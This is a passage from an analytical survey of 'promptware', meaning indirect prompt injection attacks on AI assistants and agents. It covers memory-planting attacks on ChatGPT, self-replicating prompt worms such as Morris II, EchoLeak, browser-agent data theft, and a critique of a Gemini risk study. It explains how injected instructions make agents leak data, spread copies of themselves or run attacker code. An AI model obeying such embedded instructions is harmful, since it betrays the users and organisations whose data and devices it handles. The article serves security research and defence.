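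The survey's table has a persistence entry for seventeen attacks. Nine are retrieval-dependent and six are retrieval-independent. The other two have their own labels because AgentHopper keeps its instructions in a code repository and Reprompt lasts only for a session.

Brodt and colleagues write that retrieval-dependent persistence makes reactivation probable and that retrieval-independent persistence "guarantees it". The second claim is too strong, because memory guarantees that the model will read the instruction again, but the model may still not follow it. A planted memory can also be easier to remove than a malicious email, which may be one of thousands. The user can delete the memory from a single list, but few people have a reason to look there.

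### Spyware in ChatGPT's memory

*Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a September 2024 post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack of the second kind on ChatGPT's app for Mac computers. It begins when the user asks ChatGPT to read a web page or document that contains a malicious prompt. The prompt makes ChatGPT save an instruction with its memory tool. In every later conversation, that instruction makes ChatGPT load an invisible image from the attacker's server and include the user's messages and its own replies in the request, so the attacker can read them.

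Rehberger had already reported one part of this, the theft of data through images, in April 2023. That December, OpenAI made the web version of ChatGPT check whether an address was safe to load, but the iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the Mac and Android apps came out in 2024 with the same weakness. ChatGPT's new memory feature made the weakness more serious, because one visit to a malicious page could now expose every later conversation.

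In May 2024, Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. He sent a demonstration of the full attack in June, and OpenAI released a fix for the Mac app in September.

OpenAI's fix stopped ChatGPT from sending conversations out through images, but Rehberger's post states that a web page or document could still write to the memory. An attacker could therefore still plant a persistent instruction to give misleading answers. Rehberger demonstrated the attack on the live product and reported no victims in his post.

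### What Microsoft found in "Summarize with AI" links

Companies have since tried to plant memories in real users' assistants for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. It found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, all intended to influence what an assistant remembered.

Most of the prompts were behind buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". The pre-filled request asks for a summary of the page, as the user expects, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. The most aggressive prompts added whole passages of marketing copy. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including website plugins, advertised as a way to increase a site's presence in AI memory.

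Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and compares it to adware, which also stays with the user and promotes products without clear consent. The comparison is reasonable because a planted memory can affect answers long after the user has left the page, unlike hidden text that skews one search summary. However, these prompts change only what the assistant tells the user, so they count as promptware only under the wider definitions.

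The study counts attempts but does not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether any assistant changed a recommendation. Microsoft says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its assistant, Copilot. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who commits millions to a recommended supplier is hypothetical.

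Microsoft's warning that the reader's assistant "may already be compromised" is therefore a guess. The figures could also be too low, since a search of email traffic misses buttons on websites. The figures do show that ordinary companies, not only security researchers, now write prompts meant to persist in other people's assistants.

Microsoft also suggests that the advertising could help a more serious attacker. Many of the promoted sites have comment sections or forums, and an assistant that has stored such a site as trustworthy might give extra weight to a malicious prompt that a stranger posts there. Microsoft does not report having tested this.

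### Receiving new orders through prompts

In SpAIware, the attacker has to decide what the memory will do before planting it. In ChatGPT ZombAI, which Rehberger demonstrated a month later, the planted memory directs ChatGPT to a page of instructions that the attacker can edit. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes this as a central command-and-control system for many ChatGPT instances. The attacker can give all of them new instructions by editing that one page.

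This is slower than control over an infected computer. ChatGPT looks for orders only during a conversation, so the attacker has to wait until each victim uses it. According to Brodt and colleagues, command and control requires both persistence and an application that can fetch text from the internet.

Reprompt, an attack that the security company Varonis published in January 2026, works without a planted memory. After the victim clicks the pre-filled link, the attacker's prompt makes Microsoft Copilot repeatedly fetch new instructions from the attacker's server. The attacker can therefore request different data during the session. The link contains only the first instruction, so a person or filter examining it cannot tell what the attacker will request later.

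Researchers demonstrated both ZombAI and Reprompt on commercial assistants. The survey's table does not record whether OpenAI or Microsoft has since fixed them.

Other attacks use the prompt only to start a conventional program, which then gives the attacker remote control. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* describes a malicious prompt that gets Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to run Sliver, a remote-control program that both security testers and criminals use. The attacker can then reach everything on the machine where Codex is working, including source code and any passwords or keys in its settings.

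The two types of attack have similar names but call for different responses. Once Sliver is running, the attacker no longer needs the model to obey, so retraining the model or deleting its memories does not end the attacker's control. But Sliver is an ordinary program that makes ordinary network connections, so security software may recognise it. In ZombAI, the attacker's orders are sentences on a web page, and the application carries them out with its usual tools, so there is no separate program to find. The attacker loses control if the model stops obeying, the application can no longer reach the page, or the user deletes the memory.

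### Whether remote control needs persistence

Brodt and colleagues state that command and control requires an earlier persistence stage. Reprompt tests this claim because it lasts for only one session.

Brodt and colleagues count a malicious instruction as persistent if it survives beyond a single inference (one run of the model) and keeps its foothold "across different sessions". Reprompt meets only the first condition, so they list its persistence as "session-scoped", a category that falls under neither of their two kinds of persistence.

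If persistence includes surviving within a session, the claim is true but uninformative. An attacker who controls an application over several steps needs something to last for those steps. Nearly any injected text would also count as persistent, since applications normally keep earlier messages in the context window until the conversation ends.

Promptware can receive new commands without persistence, if persistence means surviving from one session to the next. Reprompt is one example. Another is a 2023 demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, in which a compromised model fetched new commands without using long-term memory. Some ordinary malware also exists only in a computer's working memory and takes orders from a remote server until the computer restarts.

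Remote control lasts only as long as something makes the application request the next order. In ZombAI, the memory entry does this, and in Reprompt, the exchange with the attacker's server does. This difference affects cleanup, because closing the session ends Reprompt, but a ZombAI victim who then opens a new conversation restores the attacker's control.

### A prompt that copies itself

Five months before they introduced the word "promptware", Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, defined a self-replicating prompt as one that makes a model do the following:

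G(w‖x‖y) → payload‖x

*G* is the language model, and the text in brackets is what it reads. The symbol ‖ joins pieces of text end to end. The self-replicating prompt is *x*, and *w* and *y* are whatever text comes before and after it, such as the other emails in the context window. The arrow means "produces". *Payload* is the harmful text that the model writes, for example an insult or a list of private phone numbers. (Elsewhere, the payload of a malicious prompt usually means the part that states the harmful action, not the result.)

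The second *x* in the formula means that the model's output contains the prompt that produced it. If another application reads that output, its model also receives *x* and includes it in its own output. The surrounding text will be different, and the payload may be too.

Cohen and colleagues also give a simpler form, G(x) → x, in which the output is identical to the input. Their example is a picture that carries both a message and a hidden prompt, so reproducing the picture spreads both.

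In a later version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues split *x* into three parts: a jailbreak, an instruction to copy the text, and an instruction to do harm. All three have to appear in the model's output for the prompt to keep spreading. If the model copied only the harmful instruction, the next application might act on it but wouldn't pass it on.

Copying can fail, although the arrow makes it look certain. A model may refuse, leave out a sentence or reword the prompt. An actual worm's spread therefore depends on how often copying succeeds.

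### Morris II, from one email assistant to the next

Cohen and colleagues made a worm from such prompts and named it Morris II, after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. To avoid releasing it, they ran it only against email assistants they had built themselves.

The first version of the paper describes two ways to spread. In the active one, an email carries an image with a hidden prompt. The model repeats the prompt in its output, which also leads the application to forward the message, so the worm spreads as soon as the email arrives. The passive one uses text that stays stored among the user's emails until the assistant retrieves it. Across the two methods, the researchers tested Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, a model that accepts images, on virtual machines with their own emails.

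The later version concentrates on the passive route:

1. The attacker emails the first victim, whose assistant stores the message with the rest of the mail.
2. The victim later asks the assistant to draft or improve an email. The assistant retrieves the stored emails most similar to the task, which may include the attacker's.
3. If they do, the model writes a normal email and adds a copy of the prompt and a list of private details from the victim's other messages.
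4. The victim sends the email. The recipient's assistant stores it, and the process can begin again.

The attacker does nothing more after sending the first email and never receives the stolen details. The prompt can influence what the model writes but not whom the application sends it to. The harm is that victims expose private information to the people they email.

For the main test, the researchers used emails from 20 employees of Enron, the failed energy company whose messages are a standard research collection. Each employee's mailbox held 100 emails plus the worm. The researchers ran 3,000 trials with Gemini 1.5 Flash, divided equally among writing an email from a subject line, improving a draft, and answering a message. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails at a time, the worm was retrieved, copied itself and listed private data in about 20% of the trials that involved improving a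 draft or answering a message. The rate was lower for emails written from a subject line because the malicious email's opening mentioned Enron and subject lines seldom did.

The researchers conclude that the worm should reach a new assistant about once in every five emails. That rate depends heavily on the mailboxes being small. An assistant that picked 20 emails at random from a mailbox of 100 would include the worm 20% of the time, so the malicious email seems to have done little better than chance, unless the copying often failed. In a mailbox of 10,000 emails, the chance would fall to 0.2%. Retrieval is not random, so an attacker who knows what the victim writes about could do much better than that, but the experiment does not show how much better.

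In the paper's other results, the chance of retrieval varied with the worm's opening text and the software used to measure similarity. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it included the worm 77.1% of the time if the worm opened with a paragraph about Enron, but only 19.5% if the worm opened with general praise for the recipient's work. When it retrieved 60%, the rate was 57.1% with Google's software and 19.9% with the weakest of the four alternatives.

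Retrieving more emails makes the worm more likely to enter the context window, but it also makes the stolen data less accurate. When Cohen and colleagues had the worm collect only email addresses, its accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.78 with 10 emails in the context window to 0.58 with 100. The model also invented more addresses, often by guessing them from people's names.

The researchers next tested how long the worm could survive by passing it through chains of 20 employees, assuming each time that the assistant had retrieved it. Up to the eleventh hop, the assistant both copied the prompt and produced private data in more than 90% of attempts, whether the context window held 10 emails or 100. By the twentieth hop, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on the number of emails.

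Copying rates also varied by model. With ten emails in the context window, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still copied the worm nearly every time at the end of a 20-hop chain, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate had fallen to 64%. Because a chain that loses the prompt cannot recover it, even 64% after 20 hops means that roughly 98% of copies succeeded at each hop. These models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

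People could also stop the worm. The researchers acknowledge that a user can see the copied prompt and the list of private details at the end of the draft. An attacker might be able to hide the prompt, but not the private details. The tests did not include anyone who might have read a draft and deleted them.

*Prompt Injection 2.0*, a 2025 survey, describes Morris II as spreading "without user interaction". This is true of an assistant that forwards or answers mail by itself, but in the later version of the attack a person asks for each email and sends it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains more carefully that "zero-click" means the victim need not open an attachment or follow a link, although the application must still store, retrieve and process the malicious text. It treats the Morris II study as evidence that such a worm is feasible,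 not that one has spread on public email systems.

Cohen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Google, and later to LangChain, whose software they had used to build the assistant. They did not attack a particular commercial product, so no single patch would fix the problem. Their proposed detector looks for output that repeats the input.

### How many new infections one victim causes

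Whether a worm grows or dies out depends on how many new victims each existing one produces. For a worm like Morris II, the expected number is:

R = n × p × c

*n* is the number of emails a victim writes with the assistant's help. *p* is the chance that the assistant retrieves the malicious message for a given email, and *c* is the chance that the model then copies it into that email. The formula assumes that every email goes to a different person who has a vulnerable assistant and is not yet infected, and that nobody removes the copied text.

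In a hypothetical network, each victim writes 40 emails, the retrieval chance is 0.2 and the copying chance is 0.95, so R = 40 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 7.6. The first victim infects about eight people, and the third round of infections adds about 440. If the retrieval chance is only 0.02, as it might be in a larger mailbox, R falls to 0.76, and the worm infects about three more people on average before it dies out.

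The second case is less reassuring because a malicious email that nobody deletes can still infect people months later. If the victim eventually writes 400 emails instead of 40, R returns to 7.6, provided the chance of retrieval does not fall further as the mailbox fills up. A low chance of retrieval may therefore only slow the worm.

Most recipients may not have a vulnerable assistant. If only one in ten does, R is a tenth as large in every case. The worm would spread most easily inside an organisation where everyone uses the same assistant and writes about the same subjects.

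*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the version of the paper published at the ACM CCS security conference, renames the worm RAGworm. It reports much faster spread, with each infected assistant compromising 20 new ones within the first one to three days. At the earlier rate of one infection per five emails, this would take about 100 emails to different people, or 33 to 100 a day. Few office workers send that many, so the result probably depends on busy mailboxes or a higher success rate per email.

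### Spreading between agents, code repositories and accounts

Morris II relies on a person's email to spread. Researchers have also shown self-copying prompts that spread through other connections, and a survey by Brodt and colleagues includes three of these prompts.

| | What carries the prompt | What it reaches next | Where researchers ran it | Fix recorded in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
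| Morris II | Emails written with an assistant | The recipient's assistant | Laboratory | None |
| Prompt Infection | Messages between agents | Another agent in the same system | Research demonstration, with no product named in the survey | None |
| AgentHopper | Code repositories | Another developer's coding agent | Demonstration on AI coding assistants | None |
| ZombieAgent | Emails or files | Another ChatGPT user | Live ChatGPT service | None |

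All four are demonstrations by researchers, not attacks on unwilling victims. The survey does not track fixes, so the last column does not show whether the attacks still work.

In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari moved the self-copying prompt inside a single application. A web page, PDF or email carries the malicious prompt to one agent, which passes it to the next agent in its output. The prompt needs no retrieval or second user to spread, because the agents already read each other's messages to cooperate. It can therefore spread much faster than one that waits for somebody to write an email, but it stays within the application unless an agent can send it outside. The survey records no persistence for it.

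Newer work suggests that messages between agents remain a weak point. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents, and the attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time before the researchers added defences. That figure covers several kinds of manipulation, not just prompts that copy themselves.

AgentHopper, which Rehberger presented in December 2025, spreads through Git repositories, where programmers store and share a project's code and its history. A coding agent reads a malicious instruction in one repository and adds it to others that the developer can change. When colleagues download those repositories, their own agents may read it too. Because the repository both hides the instruction and spreads it, Brodt and colleagues gave this form of persistence a separate label.

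Spreading through code repositories has some advantages for an attacker over spreading by email. Coding agents routinely read and change files, and many can also run commands. One popular repository may reach thousands of developers. But Git records every change, so a reviewer may notice the added text, and investigators can trace when it arrived and remove it. This is harder with an email worm, which leaves copies in many private mailboxes.

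ZombieAgent, from January 2026, can spread and also uses the kind of memory attack that Rehberger had shown in SpAIware. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a legitimate-looking file that contains malicious instructions. When the user shares it with ChatGPT, ChatGPT saves the instructions to its long-term memory. From then on, ChatGPT carries out the attacker's task before it answers any question. In the demonstration, the task was to leak sensitive data.

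One way Radware got the data out was through images, the same general method that OpenAI had blocked in the Mac app in September 2024. The details differ, so the earlier fix did not necessarily fail, but it did not block every version of the method. By 2026, ChatGPT also had access to much more. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* notes that businesses connect it to Gmail, GitHub, Jira and Teams. A planted memory could therefore reach a company's files and messages as well as the user's conversations.

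Brodt and colleagues say ZombieAgent also replicates itself. That makes it a more complete worm than SpAIware, which stays in one account, and a more persistent one than Morris II, which acts only when retrieved. The attack can persist in the memory of each victim's AI assistant while spreading to other people through emails or files.

### Worms built in 2026

More recent research has moved from single products to connected groups of agents. *ClawWorm* (March 2026), by Zhang and colleagues, studies attacks that spread by themselves across such groups. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026) examines worms that can cross from one agent platform to another, which lets them reach beyond a single company's customers. The researchers worked in controlled environments and informed the platforms' maintainers before publishing.

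*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, published in June 2026, describes a different kind of threat: a worm that uses a language model to study each computer it encounters and work out how to break in. It can devise methods as it goes, whereas a conventional worm carries a fixed set and fails against a machine that none of them fits. The researchers who built the worm hosted the model themselves and ran the worm inside a sealed virtual network.

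The June worm is not promptware, because the model it uses belongs to the attacker. It attacks ordinary computers, including those with no AI software, so a defence against malicious prompts would not stop it. Morris II, by contrast, can infect only people whose software reads text with a language model and acts on the result.

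## Which systems are at risk and how serious the harm is

The harm a malicious prompt can do depends on what data the targeted application can read, what actions it can take, and how it can send information out. An assistant that only summarises public web pages can mislead its user but has no private data to leak. If its developer connects it to a mailbox and a bank account, a malicious prompt could also expose emails or move money.

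### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the application has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker can influence, and it can send data to the outside world. The theft fails if any one of these conditions is missing.

Many applications meet these conditions without anyone intending it. A mailbox tool meets the first two by itself, because the mailbox is private and anybody can write to it. GitHub's official connector for AI agents met all three because it could read bug reports from the public, access private code repositories, and publish proposed code changes.

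The data's way out is often the hardest condition to recognise, because it can be an ordinary link or, as in SpAIware, an image. Willison lists products in which researchers found such attacks, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025, with others from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Slack, xAI and Anthropic in between. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the way out. Closing it prevents the theft, but the application may still obey the attacker in other ways. This fix also requires one vendor to control the whole product. A user who connects one company's mailbox tool to another company's browser tool may create the dangerous combination, and neither company can fix it.

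The trifecta describes only data theft. To delete someone's calendar events or switch on their boiler, an attacker needs a way to get a malicious prompt into the system and a tool that can carry out the action, but doesn't need access to private data or a way to send data out.

Remote code execution is a partial exception to the rule that an application's own capabilities limit the harm. Brodt and colleagues warn that it can start a new, unrelated attack, which may reach far more of the computer and the network than the application's developer planned for.

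### Six kinds of system

| System | What it reads | What it can do | Worst likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise assistant | Company emails, chats and documents | Answer questions, sometimes send messages | Theft of company data |
| Browser or search assistant | Web pages, and sometimes the user's logged-in accounts | Report what it finds, or click and post as the user | A misleading answer, or theft from those accounts |
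| Coding assistant | Source code, bug reports and documentation | Edit files and run commands | Control of the developer's computer, or a hidden flaw in the software |
| Computer-use agent | Whatever is on the screen or in the files | Operate programs as the user would | Control of the computer |
| Home assistant | Messages, calendars and shared files | Operate household devices and phone applications | Surveillance or a break-in |
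| Agent that holds money | Messages from customers or the public | Transfer funds | Loss of everything it can spend |

These categories overlap. Google's Gemini assistant, for example, reads email, opens web pages and controls household devices.

If an agent holds money, an attacker can take only as much as the agent can spend. The Freysa game gave its agent control of the whole prize pool, so one successful message emptied it.

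### EchoLeak and enterprise assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails, chats and documents. In January 2025, Aim Security reported a flaw in it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

The attacker sends the employee one email containing a malicious prompt. When Copilot later retrieves that email, the prompt makes it find private information elsewhere in the employee's Microsoft 365 data and put it into a web address that leads to the attacker's server. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack combined several bypasses to get past Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts and a safeguard that removes links.

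Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, treats EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. He says the data leaves when someone clicks the link, whereas Reddy and Gujral classify EchoLeak as zero-click. Even without a click, Copilot must fetch the email for the attack to work, since Brodt and colleagues list its persistence as retrieval-dependent.

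Field Effect's *critical vulnerability in microsoft 365 copilot* lists chat histories, documents and files on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, among the data at risk. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Aim's researchers objected that an email with few privileges should have no connection to privileged data. Copilot had acted as a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its privileges for someone who lacks them.

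EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for software flaws. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The score therefore reflects what an attacker could have done rather than any known loss of data.

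Salesforce limited where its enterprise assistant, Agentforce, could send data by allowing it to contact only approved web domains, but one of those domains had expired. In the ForcedLeak attack, researchers bought it for $5. They could then submit a malicious prompt through a public enquiry form and have customer records sent to that domain, which was still on the approved list.

### IdentityMesh and browsers

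A browser agent can do more harm than a search assistant because it works in a browser where the user may already be logged in to email, a bank and an employer's systems. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but the agent can move from site to site as the user would.

*IdentityMesh* (Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg, 2025) describes such an attack on Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. The attacker posts a bug report on GitHub with instructions disguised as steps for fixing the bug. When a developer uses Comet to review the report, its agent opens Gmail, reads the latest email, pastes the contents into a public comment under the report, and then marks the bug as resolved.

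The attacker does not need the developer's password, because Comet uses accounts that are already open. Blocking unknown web addresses would not help, since the data leaves through GitHub, which the developer uses for work, in a comment posted under the developer's own name.

Lanyado and colleagues at the security vendor Lasso give no severity score, catalogue number or fix for IdentityMesh. They present it as a weakness of any agent that combines several of a user's accounts. In another of their scenarios, the person running a customer-support agent asks it only to deal with the latest tickets. The agent reads a malicious ticket, collects internal material from Notion and Slack, and publishes it on GitHub.

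In March 2026, Zenity, another security vendor, announced further attacks on Comet. One let the attacker access files on the user's computer and steal data while the agent kept returning the results the user expected. In IdentityMesh, by contrast, the developer could have noticed a strange comment. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury called the problem inherent in such agents, though Zenity has a commercial interest in this view because it sells protection for them.

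### Coding assistants and computer-use agents

Coding assistants account for seven of the survey's twenty-one cases from 2025 and January 2026, more than any other category. According to Brodt and colleagues, these assistants attract interest because they can run code and access passwords and keys.

One of the seven is CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot from August 2025. The malicious prompt could be in source code, a bug report or a web page. When Copilot read it, the prompt bypassed a control and led to remote code execution. The survey also records that the attack's persistence did not depend on retrieval.

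Brodt and colleagues give neither a severity score nor a fix for this flaw, so it can't be compared directly with EchoLeak from their account. The possible harm was broader, though. EchoLeak let an attacker read what Copilot could retrieve, while an attacker who can run code may also alter or delete files and install other malware.

An attacker can steal data through a coding assistant without taking over the computer. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, summarises a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor on Google's coding application Antigravity. A web page disguised as a guide for developers contained instructions in type one pixel high. These instructions made the assistant collect passwords and code, then use its browser agent to send them to a malicious site.

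An attack on a developer can also harm the people who use the developer's software. In another case from the survey, the security company Trail of Bits showed that a malicious bug report could make GitHub Copilot add a backdoor to a software project, and that the change could pass human review. Everyone who then installed the software would be exposed, including people who have never used an AI assistant.

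Computer-use agents combine the risks of browsers and coding assistants, because they can open almost any program the user can. In a January 2026 case, a Word document presented as instructions for a new skill made Anthropic's Claude Cowork send out the user's files. People often download skills to save time, and an agent has little basis for rejecting commands in a file that is supposed to instruct it.

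### Fourteen attacks on Google's assistants

*Invitation Is All You Need!* covers a wider range of harms than any of these single cases. Nassi and colleagues examined three Gemini assistants: the web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant. They assume the attacker knows the victim's email address and can send an email, a calendar invitation or a shared file with a malicious prompt in its title or subject.

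The researchers sorted fourteen scenarios into five classes. Short-term context poisoning affects one conversation, and long-term memory poisoning affects later ones. In tool misuse, the agent that read the malicious text also performs the harmful action. In automatic agent invocation, a different agent performs it. In automatic app invocation, which works only on Android, the assistant opens another app on the phone.

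| Class | Scenario | Risk rating | Evidence in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive replies | High | Demonstrated |
| | Spam | Medium | Demonstrated |
| | Phishing | Very high | Argued from the spam attack |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Low | Earlier work by Johann Rehberger |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium | Demonstrated |
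| Automatic agent invocation | Opening a window | Critical | Demonstrated |
| | Switching on a boiler | High | Demonstrated |
| | Switching on lights | High | Demonstrated |
| Automatic app invocation | Starting a file download | Medium | Demonstrated |
| | Finding the victim's approximate location | High | Demonstrated |
| | Streaming video of the victim | Critical | Demonstrated |
| | Stealing meeting titles | Very high | Demonstrated |
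| | Stealing emails | Critical | Demonstrated with a subject line |
| | A worm | Critical | Argued from the email attack |

Nassi and colleagues write that they demonstrated all fourteen, but their descriptions support only eleven. For phishing, they reason that an attacker who can make the assistant recommend a fundraising page could also make it recommend a fake login page. This is convincing, because only the link changes. The worm requires more steps, which the researchers did not try. The attacker's server would have to collect the victim's contacts from stolen emails and write new malicious emails to them.

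The evidence for attacks through shared documents is also weaker than for those through invitations and emails. The paper names all three as sources of attack, and its summary table lists documents for the first two attack classes. But the text describes those demonstrations as using invitations, and Nassi, Cohen and Yair write on the study's website that they demonstrated every attack in the paper with a calendar invitation.

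The assumed attacker is often someone the victim knows, such as a jealous spouse, a boss who wants to know where an employee is, or a former friend. To find the victim's location, the attacker makes the assistant open a web page on the attacker's server, which records the phone's IP address. That typically gives a town or neighbourhood, not a street address.

Nassi and colleagues also expect attacks on strangers. Someone could put a malicious prompt in the name of a fake restaurant on Google Maps and wait for people to ask Gemini where to eat. Other systems, such as Apple's notification summaries, run a model whenever a message arrives, so an attacker would not have to wait for the user to ask anything. The study did not test either attack.

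### How the study scores risk

The risk score adapts ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cyber risks to cars. It combines a likelihood rating with an impact rating.

For likelihood, the researchers score six factors from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks, and take the average. An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and one from 1.8 up to 2.4 counts as "likely". Under the paper's definitions, the window and phishing attacks score as follows:

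| Factor | Window | Phishing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 3 | A laptop or smartphone is enough |
| Expertise | 2 | 2 | The attacker needs about the skills of a computing graduate |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 | The attacker can act at any time |
| Knowledge | 2 | 2 | The attacker needs the victim's email address |
| Preparation time | 3 | 3 | Less than a day |
| User interaction | 2 | 0 | The victim asks a routine question, or has to hand over personal details |
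| **Average** | **15/6 = 2.5** | **13/6 ≈ 2.17** | |

The window attack is therefore "very likely" and phishing is "likely". The other attacks have the same likelihood score as the window attack.

An attack's overall impact is the highest of its four ratings, for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. Opening a window, for example, has a negligible financial impact, a minor operational impact because the user can close it again, and a severe safety impact because a burglar could climb in. The privacy impact is critical because somebody could photograph the victim at home, so the overall impact is also critical.

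A matrix then combines the likelihood and impact ratings. A "very likely" threat with a "critical" impact is a critical risk, the highest level. Phishing also has a critical impact, because victims may reveal passwords or card numbers, but it is less likely, so its risk is "very high".

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats are a high to critical risk. Their list puts ten of fourteen threats in that range (four critical, two very high and four high), which is 71%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. In a conference talk later in 2025, they counted fifteen exploits, and eleven of fifteen would be 73%. Of the eleven attacks they demonstrated themselves, eight are rated high to critical, which is also 73%.

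The ratings are also slightly inconsistent on disinformation. The researchers describe its impact as minor in the text, which should make it a medium risk under the matrix, but they list it as low. This doesn't affect the share rated high or above.

### What the risk score leaves out

The likelihood score doesn't account for how often an attack works. Nassi and colleagues published videos of successful attacks but no success rates. A prompt that works half the time and one that works once in 200 attempts would get the same score if they needed the same equipment, skill and preparation. A rating of "very likely" therefore means the attack is easy to attempt.

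Ease matters because sending an invitation takes almost no effort. If 0.5% of 10,000 invitations succeeded, there would be 50 victims. But a person worried about a particular stalker needs to know the chance of success against their own account, which the score doesn't measure.

The score has no separate term for defences. A defence lowers the score only if the attacker then needs better equipment or more skill, knowledge or time, or if the attack requires more from the victim. A filter that randomly blocks nine in ten invitations does neither, so the score stays the same even though the number of victims falls by 90%.

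Averaging creates another problem, because five easy requirements can outweigh an impossible one. Suppose the window attack worked only for someone with a copy of Gemini's internal code. Its knowledge score would fall from 2 to 0 and its average to 2.17, which is still "likely". With a critical impact, the risk would be "very high", even though hardly anyone could carry out the attack. Multiplying the factors would avoid this, since a single zero would make the result zero.

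The window attack scores exactly 15 points, the minimum for "very likely" with six factors. One point fewer would make it "likely" and lower its risk from critical to very high.

A small error in the likelihood scores would change the labels on the worst attacks more than the overall share of attacks rated high or above. If every attack rated "very likely" dropped to "likely", none would be critical, but the same ten would still be high or very high. If all fourteen dropped to "moderately likely", six (43%) would still be high or very high.

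The percentage depends more on the impact ratings, some of which are hard to defend. The safety scale rates an attack as "moderate" even if its effect on the victim's home is negligible, such as switching on the lights, and the matrix converts this to a high risk. If the lights and boiler attacks were not counted as high risks, the share would be eight of fourteen, or 57%. On the other hand, the researchers rate the financial impact of an open window as negligible, though they warn that it could let in a burglar. In rating stolen emails, they assume that the attacker obtains sensitive messages, but the demonstration sent out only the subject line of one email.

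Calendar settings also affect the chance of success. A Google Calendar user can choose to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after responding by email. With either stricter setting, a stranger's invitation may never reach the calendar that Gemini reads. The score does not include these settings, and its only requirement is that the attacker know the victim's address.

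Nassi and colleagues reply that most people probably keep the default setting, that some attackers are people the victim knows, and that people may avoid the middle option because Google warns that it can show senders they are not in the user's contacts. They do not measure how many people use each setting. Their second point is strong, because a spouse or colleague would get past the filter for unknown senders. Calendar settings also do not stop attacks by email, the method the researchers used for both the video and the email theft.

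If an extra step by the victim counted as "special interaction", that factor would fall from 2 to 1. The average would then be 14/6, or about 2.33, and the window attack would still be a very high risk. The ratings help decide which attacks Google should fix first, but they do not predict how many people attackers will harm.

### Google's reply

Besides the short statement in which Google called the techniques "theoretical", Nassi and colleagues printed a longer one. In it, Google said the research "demonstrated theoretical scenarios" but credited the researchers with helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". Google also said it had fixed the issues and rerun the researchers' prompts to check the new defences.

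The first contribution the paper claims is a set of attacks on the assistants that Google's customers were using, though it does not directly address the word "theoretical". The researchers sent Google videos with their report. They write that the defences Google described publicly in June 2025 were either ineffective or not yet in place during the study.

"Theoretical" is accurate for the worm, which nobody built for Gemini, and arguably for phishing, but not for the other attacks the researchers carried out, which included making a real assistant open a real window. Google may have meant that no customer had suffered one of these attacks. The experiments do not contradict that, because the researchers attacked only themselves.

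### What has happened outside research

Writers on this subject often use "real-world" for any attack on a commercial product. The full title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click exploit of its kind, although Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against a customer. Nassi and colleagues advertised fifteen "real-world exploits" that they had tried on their own accounts. Such exploits show that a product was vulnerable, but they don't show that criminals attacked it or that anyone lost something.

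The evidence of attempts is better. Microsoft counted planted recommendations, and Google measured malicious injections on the open web. People outside research wrote both kinds of prompt to use on others.

Criminals also appear to be developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), an August 2026 article on the trade site eSecurity Planet. Ready-made tools would let people with little skill carry out attacks that others designed. The report is evidence of intent, but it does not by itself establish that the tools work or that anyone has used them successfully.

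| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | A commercial assistant could leak company data | That any customer lost data |
| The Gemini study | An invitation could control devices and applications | That anyone attacked another person this way |
| Microsoft's count of links | Companies tried to influence other people's assistants | That recommendations changed |
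| Google's web measurement | Malicious injections became more common | That they succeeded |
| Underhill's report | Criminals were reportedly developing tools | That the tools caused losses |
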